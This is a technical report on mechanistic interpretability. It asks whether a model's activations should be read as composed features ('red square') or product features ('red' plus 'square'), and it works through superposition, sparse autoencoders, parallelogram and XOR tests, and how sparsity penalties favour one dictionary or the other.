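# Composed and product features: which decomposition of a model's activations matches its computation

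## Activations, directions and sparse dictionaries

When an image model processes a picture of a red square, the numbers inside one of its layers can often be described exactly either as "red" plus "square" or as a single item, "red square". Which description matches the computation the model carries out with those numbers?

The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal computation. Engineers design the training procedure but do not specify what the network learns, so researchers have to work out the mechanisms after training. They usually begin by splitting a layer's activations, the numbers it computes, into parts with a recognisable meaning. Many tools for this use only one layer's activations, and a split that describes those activations perfectly may still misrepresent the model's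 computation.

### How a later layer reads an activation

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called the activation and written h, for each position in the input. In a language model, each position is roughly a word or word fragment. We can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the main activation is a running sum. It starts as an encoding of the input, and every later component adds its own output to it, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes.

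A neuron in a later layer reads the activation in a simple way. It has a list of weights w, one per entry of h, and a single number b, the bias, and it computes

output = ReLU(w · h + b)

The dot product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds the results. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If w = (1, −1) and b = −0.5, then for h = (3, 2) the neuron computes 3 − 2 − 0.5 and outputs 0.5. For h = (3, 4), the sum is −1.5 and the output is zero. Adding (5, 5) to either activation would not change the output, because (5, 5) is at right angles to w. The neuron's output depends only on the activation's component along w. Attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions, also begin with dot products of this kind.

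The activation h = (3, 2) can be described as 3 times the direction (1, 0) plus 2 times the direction (0, 1), or as one copy of the direction (3, 2). In the first description the neuron receives contributions of 3 and −2, and in the second it receives a single contribution of 1. The total is 1 either way. Every other component also receives the same h under both descriptions, so swapping one exact description for another inside the running model does not change its output. The most obvious test, replacing an activation with its reconstruction and checking whether the model still works, therefore cannot distinguish "red" plus "square" from "red square" if both reconstructions are exact.

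In practice, reconstructions are rarely exact, and the errors can make the model much worse. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions left the model about as good as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. These errors are serious, but they don't help us choose between two accurate descriptions.

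### Directions and superposition

Both descriptions of the red square treat an activation as a sum of meaningful directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis the form that much later work started from: each feature has a direction in activation space, and a layer holding several features contains the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Part of the evidence was an older finding about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The paper also argued from architecture that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature with one dot product, whereas a feature stored in some other way would take more than one step to retrieve.

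This formulation combined two claims, as Chris Olah, who co-wrote it, acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, and the second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, so that combining features means adding their vectors and intensifying a feature means scaling its vector. Olah thought the second claim was much deeper. The first has held up poorly. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) defined features that do not split into lower-dimensional parts that are independent or never co-occur, and Sharkey and colleagues treat the one-dimensional version as refuted. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Even its strongest version would not determine which decomposition is right for coloured shapes,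 because a direction for "red" and a direction for "red square" are equally linear.

A layer can store a feature along one direction while a later neuron reads it along another. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish these two directions in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Suppose a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), two directions that overlap heavily. A later neuron with weights (1, −1) still recovers "cat" exactly, and one with weights (0, 1) recovers "happy". For example, an activation with 2 units of "cat" and 3 of "happy" is (5, 3), and the two neurons return 2 and 3. This works because each reading direction is at right angles to the other feature's storage direction. Even an accurate list of storage directions therefore does not show which directions the model's later neurons read along.

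Superposition is the companion hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do this by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another but vastly more that are nearly so. Researchers proposed superposition to explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

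Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition arises in training, at least in a tiny network. They trained the network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them with a ReLU. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

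Representing five features in two dimensions causes interference. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a neuron reading along one of them also picks up 0.31 of the strength of each neighbouring feature and −0.81 of each of the two features on the far side. ReLU removes the negative part. A bias of −0.31 cancels one neighbour at full strength, but it also lowers the neuron's output for its own feature from 1 to 0.69. This works while features mostly occur alone and breaks down as more of them occur together, so superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs.

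Garg and colleagues showed that if at most k of m possible features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to read every feature with dot products to a fixed accuracy. They also proved that this number cannot be much smaller. For a fixed k, the number of features a layer can store therefore grows exponentially with its width.

Whether large language models do this is less certain. Researchers extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) counts this as direct evidence. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to unrelated features for other reasons and the extraction methods find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. Their caution seems right, and the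 red square is another reason for it. Counting extracted directions counts the model's features only if each direction corresponds to one feature, which is disputed.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer holds more features than dimensions, methods that return at most one direction per dimension cannot find them all. Sparse dictionary learning looks for a larger set of directions, called a dictionary, such that a weighted sum of a few of them reproduces any given activation. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the model under study. Each entry in its dictionary is called a latent and has a direction d and a value z that depends on the input.

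An SAE has two steps. The encoder computes the values of all the latents from the activation, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those values:

z = ReLU(W h + c)

ĥ = a + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, c and a are learned biases, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations.

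Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its weight λ. Without the penalty, a dictionary this large could reconstruct the activations in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless.

Two common measures of sparsity are L0, the number of active latents, and L1, written ‖z‖₁, the sum of their absolute values. For example, suppose a two-dimensional layer has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a = 0. Then z = (2, 0.5, 0) reconstructs the activation (2, 0.5) exactly. Two latents are active, so L0 is 2, and L1 is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.25, all of it from the L1 penalty.

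Researchers want to keep L0 low, but training works by small adjustments, and L0 does not respond to them. If the second latent's value falls from 0.5 to 0.01, L0 stays at 2, and it drops only when the value reaches zero. L1 decreases throughout, so it can guide training. But L1 also pulls active values below their exact levels, an effect researchers call shrinkage. In the example, the loss is lowest when each active value is λ/2 too low, at z = (1.95, 0.45, 0), where the squared error is 0.005 and the loss is 0.245. With λ = 1, the best values are (1.5, 0, 0). The weak latent is now off, as intended, but the strong one is a quarter too low. Researchers also fix every direction at length one, since otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty by halving all its values and doubling the length of all its directions, without becoming any sparser.

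According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 version is now mainly a baseline, partly because of shrinkage. Top-k SAEs keep only the k largest values on each input, commonly with k between 32 and 150, and so cap L0 directly. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and set anything below it to zero. All of these designs still favour few active latents on a given input, which favours one latent for "red square" over separate latents for "red" and "square".

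Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE to more powerful dictionary algorithms partly because of how its encoder works. They worried that a stronger method might recover features "which the model itself cannot access", whereas an SAE's encoder has much the same form as a layer of the model's own neurons. This is a sensible precaution. A neuron could therefore probably read what a latent reads, but this doesn't show that any neuron in the model does.

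### Three meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" has at least three meanings, which this report has so far treated as one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the word's loose use to real disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network.

In one use, a feature is a property of the input. Garg and colleagues define it as any function that assigns a number to a text, such as 1 if the text is a question and 0 if it isn't, and they stress that features exist independently of any language model. On this definition "red", "square" and "red square" are all features, and so are countless properties nobody would care about. Elhage and colleagues found the definition too broad, because "cat" and "car" seemed to them to be features in a way that a blend of the two is not. They considered restricting the word to properties that people can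 understand, but this would still include "red square", which is as easy to understand as "red". With some hesitation, they leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. That may be a good test of what is worth representing in general, but it concerns a larger network than the one under study.

"Feature" also refers to an entry in a learned dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues call these entries latents to avoid confusion, because they depend on how the dictionary was trained. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents, according to Barez and colleagues. Latents also depend on the training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on ordinary text had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on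 chat transcripts did.

Finally, a feature can be a variable that the model computes with. Discussing the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith used "feature" to mean a direction in activation space "with a specific function in the model". Finding a latent with a clear meaning does not show that the model computes with it. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well. They also report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

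Some philosophers doubt that there is one correct set of such variables. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanisms in other sciences span many levels, and that the best way to divide up a network depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control. An account in terms of colours and shapes and one in terms of whole objects might then both be useful. But the network's weights, not the researcher's purposes, determine whether a particular neuron responds to red things of every shape or only to red squares.

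The dispute over the red square is therefore about when a latent in a learned dictionary matches a variable that the model computes with. The SAE's loss does not measure that match. Bricken and colleagues said that their method did not use the effects of a latent's direction on the model's output, so those effects could serve as an independent check. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

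## Composed and product descriptions of the same activations

Suppose an image model processes pictures of single objects, each of them red or blue and either a square or a circle. One of its layers has two dimensions. The layer's activation is the sum of a colour vector, (2, 0) for red or (−2, 0) for blue, and a shape vector, (0, 1) for a square or (0, −1) for a circle. The four possible activations are the corners of a rectangle, and two different dictionaries reconstruct all of them exactly:

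| Object | Activation | Product representation | Composed representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 1) | "red" (2, 0) + "square" (0, 1) | "red square" (2, 1) |
| Red circle | (2, −1) | "red" (2, 0) + "circle" (0, −1) | "red circle" (2, −1) |
| Blue square | (−2, 1) | "blue" (−2, 0) + "square" (0, 1) | "blue square" (−2, 1) |
| Blue circle | (−2, −1) | "blue" (−2, 0) + "circle" (0, −1) | "blue circle" (−2, −1) |

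Colour and shape are factors, variables that each take one of several values. The product representation has one latent per factor value, and the composed representation has one latent per combination of values. Each composed direction is the sum of two product directions, so neither representation contains information that the other lacks. They differ in size once there are more colours and shapes. With 12 colours and 30 shapes, the product representation needs 12 + 30 = 42 latents and uses two on each input, while the composed one needs 12 × 30 = 360 and uses one.

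The name "product" refers to the set of objects, which mathematicians call a product set because it contains every pairing of a colour with a shape. The activations themselves are sums. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) uses "product space" in almost the opposite sense, for a space with room for every combination separately. Its "joint" representation corresponds to the composed representation, and its "factored" representation is the product representation in the table.

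Even the product dictionary is not unique. If we add (0, 5) to both colour vectors and subtract it from both shape vectors, all four activations stay the same, but "red" now points in a very different direction. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) point out that such shifts are possible whenever activations are sums of factor vectors, and they conclude that a single factor vector has no meaning by itself. The difference between the red and blue vectors is always (4, 0). The individual vectors become unique only with a further convention, such as keeping any overall mean separate and requiring the colour vectors to sum to zero and the shape vectors to do the same.

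### Where the example comes from

Coloured shapes entered this debate through Chris Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023), which borrowed them from a 1989 neuroscience paper by Thorpe. Olah used them to distinguish composition, where several features combine to describe an object, from superposition. Researchers often confuse the two when they say that a network spreads information over many neurons.

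Four colours and four shapes make 16 coloured shapes, which on-off neurons can represent in different ways. A local code uses one neuron for each coloured shape, 16 in all. A compositional code uses one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, with two on at a time. A dense code uses only four neurons and gives each coloured shape its own on-off pattern. Thorpe placed such codes on a single scale from local to distributed. Olah objected that the dense code goes back to representing each coloured shape as a separate item and saves neurons through superposition instead, so it is not a further step in the direction of the compositional code.

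Olah also argued that the two strategies compete. Four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 states. Features that combine freely need a distinct state for every combination, so four neurons can hold only four of them. If only one item is ever present, the same neurons can hold 16 items, though a later layer needs a non-linear step to retrieve them. The two strategies can be mixed when combinations are rare, which is the sparsity condition that superposition generally depends on.

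Olah's codes are different sets of activations, whereas the table describes a single set of activations in two ways. In the local code, each of our four objects would have its own neuron, and the activations would be (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. These are not the corners of a rectangle, and no choice of colour and shape vectors adds up to all four. A "red square" latent found in that layer could not be replaced by the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, as the one in the table can.

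Researchers often use linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a weighted sum of activations, but a successful probe for "red" is compatible with either geometry. In the local code, the probe would work perfectly by adding the activations of the red-square and red-circle neurons, yet Olah thought that this code should not count as having a "red" feature.

### The parallelogram test

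A short calculation tells the two geometries apart. Activations for our four objects are sums of a colour vector and a shape vector exactly when

h(red square) − h(red circle) − h(blue square) + h(blue circle) = 0

For the rectangle, this gives (2, 1) − (2, −1) − (−2, 1) + (−2, −1) = (0, 0). Changing a square into a circle therefore moves the activation by the same vector whether the object is red or blue, so the four points form a parallelogram. The "king" and "queen" analogy is the same test with sex and royalty as the factors.

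In *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024) turn the test into a measurement by splitting any set of activations into an overall mean, a part for each factor and an interaction part for each combination. The interaction part for the red square is a quarter of the left-hand side above. Statisticians use the same split to ask whether two treatments have separate effects or an effect in combination.

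If the layer has a third dimension, with the value 1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for red circles and blue squares, the test gives (0, 0, 4). The third dimension is an interaction direction, which carries information about the combination that no colour vector or shape vector supplies. A latent labelled "red square" therefore means "red" plus "square" in the original layer, but also includes the interaction in the three-dimensional layer. Both latents are active on exactly the same pictures, so a researcher cannot tell from the label alone which kind a latent is.

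The two geometries also differ in how many dimensions they can span. With n colours and m shapes, additive activations vary in at most (n − 1) + (m − 1) dimensions, because every other object can be reached from the red square by adding at most one of n − 1 vectors that change the colour and at most one of m − 1 vectors that change the shape. If each combination can have any activation, the nm points can span up to nm − 1 dimensions. The difference, (n − 1)(m − 1), is the number of possible interaction dimensions. For our four objects the maximums are 2 and 3, and for ten colours and ten shapes they are 18 and 99.

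Real models seem to fall in between, usually closer to the additive end. In their 2023 paper, Trager and colleagues studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and found that sums of factor vectors often approximate its embeddings of composite phrases well. The approximation can fail for a phrase like "green house", which has a meaning that "green" and "house" do not have separately. In their 2024 paper, Trager and colleagues measured interactions in a sentence encoder and found the largest ones between words with strong combined meanings. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, found partly additive structure in CLIP and two other families of image models, with nearly perpendicular directions for different factors. Models with more of this structure also did better on combinations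 that were not in their training data.

Despite that correlation, a small experiment by Trager and colleagues gives reason to be cautious about treating additive geometry as a sign that a network handles the factors separately. They trained a small transformer to predict a third symbol from two others. When each factor was its own input symbol, the activations were already roughly additive before training, while the weights were still random. When the factors did not line up with the input symbols, the additive structure appeared only during training. When the data had no factored structure, training destroyed the initial additivity. Additive geometry can thus result from training, but it can also come from the architecture, in a network that does not yet do anything useful with colour or shape.

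Few studies have tried to measure interactions in large language models directly. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an SAE on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and then a second network to predict the SAE's errors from its latents. The second network removed about 23% of the error. Products of pairs of latents made up only 4.5% of the correction, and weighted sums of latents made up the rest. This is weak evidence that interactions are small, because an SAE with a latent for "red square" has already absorbed any interaction direction for red squares. Claflin also reports a significant interaction between formality and emotion in the effects of one component on the model's output (p = 0.027), but selected that component from 7,500 for its sensitivity to the same conditions.

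### Five hidden factors in a transformer

Shai and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison of the two geometries. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences whose factors they knew exactly. Five hidden random processes ran in parallel, each emitting one symbol per step. Three of the processes used an alphabet of three symbols, and two used an alphabet of four. The researchers then replaced each combination of five symbols with its own arbitrary token, which gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. Nothing in a token indicates that it stands for five symbols.

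To predict the next token as well as possible, a model needs an estimate of the hidden state of every process. For three of the processes, the estimate is a probability for each of three states. Since these probabilities sum to one, two numbers are enough. The other two processes also need two numbers each, so a factored representation takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint representation assigns a number to every combination of states, so it takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.

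A factored representation, which stores a separate probability for each factor, is good enough when the factors are independent. Suppose the hidden colour is red with probability 0.8 and the hidden shape is a square with probability 0.7. If colour and shape are independent, the probability of a red square is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the other three combinations follow in the same way, so two numbers determine all four probabilities. But suppose we learn that the object is either a red square or a blue circle, with equal probability. The separate probabilities are now 0.5 for red and 0.5 for square, the same as if we knew nothing, so the factored representation has lost what we learned. The lost information lies along the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) over the four combinations, which has the same signs as the parallelogram test.

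In the main experiment the five processes were independent, so the factored representation lost no information. The transformer had four layers and a width of 120. At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in its activations. By the end, it took 11. The expected number is 10 for the factored representation and 135 for the joint one. A model of width 480, which had ample room for all 242 dimensions, gave a similar result, so a lack of space does not fully explain the compression.

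To check how the factors were arranged, Shai and colleagues also varied one process at a time, holding the other four fixed, and noted which dimensions the activations moved in. The dimensions for the five processes added up to 14, but the combined data filled only 12, so the factors' subspaces were close to perpendicular but overlapped a little. The factored structure was already present in the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. The result also held when each process depended on the symbols of earlier ones, as long as the processes' hidden states were independent given the observed tokens.

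Shai and colleagues also tested cases where a factored representation makes predictions less accurate. They replaced each token with a random one with some probability, up to 50%. A token was then informative about either all five processes or none, and the model could not tell which. This made the estimates of the five processes depend on one another, which a factored representation cannot express. Yet at every noise level the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At low noise they stayed near 10, while at higher noise they slowly spread into more dimensions as training continued and predictions improved. The researchers conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring. Older recurrent networks showed the same tendency more weakly.

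I would read this as good evidence about geometry, at least for small models and artificial data.

The experiments did not alter the factor subspaces to see what later layers do with them, so the results don't show whether those layers use the subspaces. The paper suggests that they do, based on the early appearance of the structure. An interaction direction could also lie in the 5% of the variance that the 95% threshold leaves out.

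### Two objects at once

Suppose a picture contains two objects instead of one, and the layer adds their activations. A red square with a blue circle gives (2, 1) + (−2, −1) = (0, 0). A red circle with a blue square gives (2, −1) + (−2, 1) = (0, 0). The activations are the same because both pictures contain one red thing, one blue thing, one square and one circle. No later layer can recover which colour went with which shape. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

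A composed dictionary can't distinguish the two pictures, because it can rebuild the activation exactly as either "red square" plus "blue circle" or "red circle" plus "blue square". Choosing one reconstruction adds information that the activation doesn't contain. An interaction direction does distinguish the pictures. In the three-dimensional layer, the first gives (0, 0, 2) and the second gives (0, 0, −2). Olah made the same point about the local code, which can represent a red circle together with a blue square because each has its own neuron.

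A transformer can also avoid the problem by keeping the two objects at different positions, so that it never adds their activations, or by labeling the objects. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses "ID" vectors, which tie properties to an object by reference. Adding these vectors to the sum would not be enough, since the total would again be the same for both pictures. The layer needs something like a separate direction for "red, belonging to object 1", which is itself a combination. The paper warns that ID vectors could show up in a dictionary as "features" that correspond to nothing in the input or output. Such latents would be hard to classify as composed or product.

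### XOR directions

The parallelogram test also limits what a single neuron can detect. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is above some threshold for red squares and blue circles, and below it for red circles and blue squares. Then the first two sums must add up to more than the other two. But in an additive layer the two pairs of activations add up to the same vector, so the totals are equal, and no such neuron can exist. The same argument rules out a linear probe for "red or square, but not both" (exclusive or, or XOR). If a probe for an XOR works reliably, the layer must contain an interaction direction.

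This makes a result in Sam Marks's *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) rather surprising. Marks set out to refute Rohin Shah's suggestion that language models often represent XORs for no obvious reason. Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the others. Probes were then trained on a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B. A probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation" was true. It is hard to think of a reason for a model to compute this. Probes also worked for other odd pairs, such as whether a text contained exactly one of "true" and "banana".

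If every direction that encodes an XOR of features is itself a feature of the model, then n binary features produce about 2ⁿ more, one for each XOR of two or more of them. A commenter used a theorem by Forster to show that linear probes can read all of these XORs only if the activations have at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. For 25 features that is about 5,800 dimensions, and LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120, so at most some of the XORs can be present, perhaps mainly those of two features.

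Evidence also suggests that the XOR directions are weak. The directions for "Alice" and for negation were among the three along which the activations varied most, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. Marks gave another argument, based on a probe trained to recognise true statements using only statements that begin with "Alice". On this data, the XOR of "true" and "Alice" is as informative as "true" itself, so the probe should rely on both. The XOR signal reverses on Bob's statements, so if it were as strong as the truth signal, the two would cancel and the probe would do no better than chance. In practice, the probe transferred well to Bob's statements, though probes trained on plain statements transferred less well to negated ones.

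Several replies argued that the XORs are by-products. If the same attention heads help to compute two features, the model may represent each one slightly differently when the other is present, and that difference is an interaction direction. Another commenter passed artificial data through random ReLU layers and found that XORs became readable when the data contained some redundancy. Marks had tested LLaMA with shuffled weights and concluded that chance alone did not explain the XORs, though interference between useful computations still might. Shah expected a few XORs that the model computes because they are useful and many more that are incidental and weaker.

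The result may not be universal either. In one attempt to repeat it on product reviews with another model, accuracy was only 75% on the XOR, compared with more than 90% on the two original features. A probe could reach 75% without an interaction direction by detecting "at least one of the two", which matches the XOR in three cases out of four. Still, a direction like "true" XOR "banana" seems most likely to be a by-product. If so, the parallelogram test can fail in a layer even though later neurons don't use the interaction that makes it fail.

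### A statistical definition

A stricter definition of a feature might settle the choice between the two descriptions. Under the one by Engels and colleagues, a group of dimensions counts as a single feature only if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are independent or never active together. Since real data rarely meet either condition exactly, they use two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information, over all rotations, that one part gives about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of the data that falls in a narrow band around a line (or, in higher dimensions, a flat surface). For the days of the week, which GPT-2 arranges in a circle, the separability index was 0.95 bits, so no rotation came close to making the two dimensions independent.

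In the original rectangle, if all four objects are equally common, colour carries no information about shape. The separability index is therefore zero, and the definition splits the activations into colour and shape, as in the product representation. If instead 90% of squares are red and 90% of circles are blue, the activations for the four objects and the network's weights stay the same. But colour now gives about 0.53 bits of information about shape, and no other rotation gives a lower value. The mixture index rises from 0.5 to 0.9, because 90% of the data now lie on the line through "red square" and "blue circle".

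So the scores change with how often the objects appear in the data, even if every later neuron responds exactly as it did before. That is reasonable for a description of the activations, but it means we can't use the definition to determine which variables the model computes with. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based", and they ran separate experiments to find out whether models use the circles.

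### Geometry and reading

Geometry and use can vary independently. Call a later neuron a separate reader if it responds to one factor whatever the value of the other, and a conjunctive reader if it responds only to a particular combination. Write x, y and z for the three coordinates of the layer, with z absent in the additive case. Simple neurons then fill all four cells:

| Geometry | Separate reader | Conjunctive reader |
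|---|---|---|
| Additive | ReLU(0.5x) outputs 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones | ReLU(0.5x + y − 1) outputs 1 for red squares and 0 for everything else |
| With an interaction direction | ReLU(0.5x) gives the same outputs and ignores z | ReLU(0.5x + y + z − 2) outputs 1 for red squares and 0 for everything else |

In the additive layer with a conjunctive reader, the neuron responds only to red squares. It receives a contribution of 1 from the colour and 1 from the shape, and its bias keeps it off unless both are present. The activations still pass the parallelogram test perfectly, so a researcher who looked only at them would probably choose the features "red" and "square" over "red square". Additive geometry does rule out some neurons, such as one for "red square or blue circle".

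The opposite mistake can occur when a layer has an interaction direction but only separate readers. The activations fail the test, a probe can decode the XOR, and a dictionary with a latent for each combination describes the layer well. But the neurons that take input from the layer have zero weight on z, so deleting the interaction direction would not change their outputs.

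## What a sparsity penalty selects

An SAE can rebuild every coloured shape exactly with either dictionary, so only the sparsity term in its loss can favour one over the other. Bushnaq and Chughtai (2025), in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argued that this term favours the composed dictionary. They said an SAE with four latents would learn "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle" even if every later layer used colour and shape separately. They thought adjusting the penalty would probably not help, because the composed dictionary is sparser and has a shorter description. They are right about sparsity in this example, but sparsity does not always favour the composed dictionary, and whether its description is shorter depends on how one writes it.

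### L0 and L1 for a red square

Suppose the four factor values have directions of length one, all at right angles to each other: "red" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "blue" is (0, 1, 0, 0), "square" is (0, 0, 1, 0) and "circle" is (0, 0, 0, 1). A red square is then (1, 0, 1, 0). The product dictionary rebuilds it from "red" and "square", each with value 1, so L0 is 2 and L1 is 2. In the composed dictionary, the "red square" direction must also have length one, so it is (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and its value is √2. L0 is then 1 and L1 is about 1.41. The other three objects give the same numbers.

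The composed dictionary has a lower L1 because the sum of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than their two lengths added together. Even after allowing for shrinkage, it also has the lower loss at every penalty weight λ small enough to leave at least one latent active.

The result depends on two other conditions. First, the dictionary has to be large enough. With 12 colours and 30 shapes, an SAE with 100 latents can fit the 42 product latents but not the 360 composed ones. Second, the strengths of colour and shape have to rise and fall together. Any sum of the four composed latents contains as much colour as shape, so they can't reconstruct a vivid red with a faint square, (1, 0, 0.5, 0). The product dictionary still needs only two latents to reconstruct it.

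### Till's argument

Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, had already described how the penalty can also leave a feature without a latent. Suppose a layer has three features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together in fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. An SAE with three latents could learn one for each feature. It could also learn "1 without 2", "2 without 1" and "1 and 2 together", leaving no latent for feature 3. This may lower the total loss, because the penalty falls on the many inputs with both 1 and 2, while the error rises only on the few with feature 3. Till doubted that more latents would solve this, because a wider SAE could use them for further combinations, including the same pair in different proportions.

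This suggested a new explanation for a pattern Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting, in which latents become more specific as the dictionary gets wider. Their 512-latent dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, while their 16,384-latent dictionary had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the model's true features might be even more fine-grained, and that narrow dictionaries summarise them. Till thought it more likely that the model has one feature for "the" and others for the topics, and that the SAE merges "the" with a topic in a single latent.

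Till proposed checking whether a merged latent's direction is roughly the sum of a "the" direction and a topic direction. That would be a good test of whether the directions combine additively, but not of which features the model uses.

As a remedy, Till also proposed adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between latents' directions, which measures how closely two directions align. A reader tried a version of it on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0, but the trial did not establish that the resulting latents were any closer to the model's features.

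### A toy experiment and its critics

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on a network whose features they knew. It was the kind of toy model that Elhage and colleagues built to study superposition, with four input features and two hidden dimensions. The features came in two sets of two, like two colours and two shapes. Each example contained one feature from each set, and all four combinations were equally common. The network learned to store the two features in each set in opposite directions, with the two sets at right angles, so the four directions formed a plus sign. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the hidden activations.

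In the first version, the two active features always had equal strength. Only one of five SAEs found any original feature. The latents mostly pointed between the arms of the plus sign, towards the combinations. In the second version, the two strengths varied independently, and the SAEs found the combinations even more cleanly, at almost every learning rate and penalty weight.

Till's cosine penalty did not help. The four diagonals of the plus sign are exactly as far apart as its four arms, so a penalty on overlap is the same for both. When the researchers penalised the absolute value of each similarity, some pairs of latents became stuck in the same direction, because moving one of them away would have first increased the penalty.

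A commenter called Lawrence raised the most important objection, which was that the data's principal directions were the diagonals. In the first version of the dataset, every activation lies on a diagonal. If both features have strength A, one diagonal latent with value √2·A replaces two latents whose values total 2A. Anders conceded that the true features of that dataset were not the intended ones, so the SAE had not really learned composed features.

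The phrase "principal directions" is a little misleading. The activations vary equally in every direction in both versions, so principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, would not single out the diagonals. The L1 argument is correct, though, and it extends to the second version. If the two strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the original directions have an average L1 of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Rebuilding the same activation from the diagonals gives an L1 of √2 times the larger strength, which averages √2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.94. Both descriptions normally use two latents, so their L0 is the same, but the average L1 is slightly lower for the diagonals. A test for statistical independence, such as the separability index of Engels and colleagues, would select the original directions on the same data, so two criteria that use only the activations can select different directions.

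Anders and colleagues also ran a version in which 75% of the examples contained a single feature. More SAEs found the original features, but not reliably, and they attributed this to the L1 penalty. I don't think the penalty explains this result. If the network still stored the features as a plus sign, with strengths uniform between 0 and 1, the original directions would have a lower average L1 than the diagonals (0.63 against 0.77) and a lower L0. An SAE that learned the diagonals would therefore have failed to minimise its loss. Till had noticed the same problem in the first version, where many SAEs missed even the diagonal solution, and suspected that such tiny networks get stuck during training.

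### Several values at once

Sparsity can also favour the product dictionary. Bushnaq gave an example with two factors of nine values each, where three values of each factor are active at a time. The product dictionary has 18 latents, of which 6 are active at a time. The composed dictionary has 81 latents, and 3 × 3 = 9 are active if every pair of active values activates its latent. Bushnaq concluded that a well-tuned SAE would learn the product dictionary.

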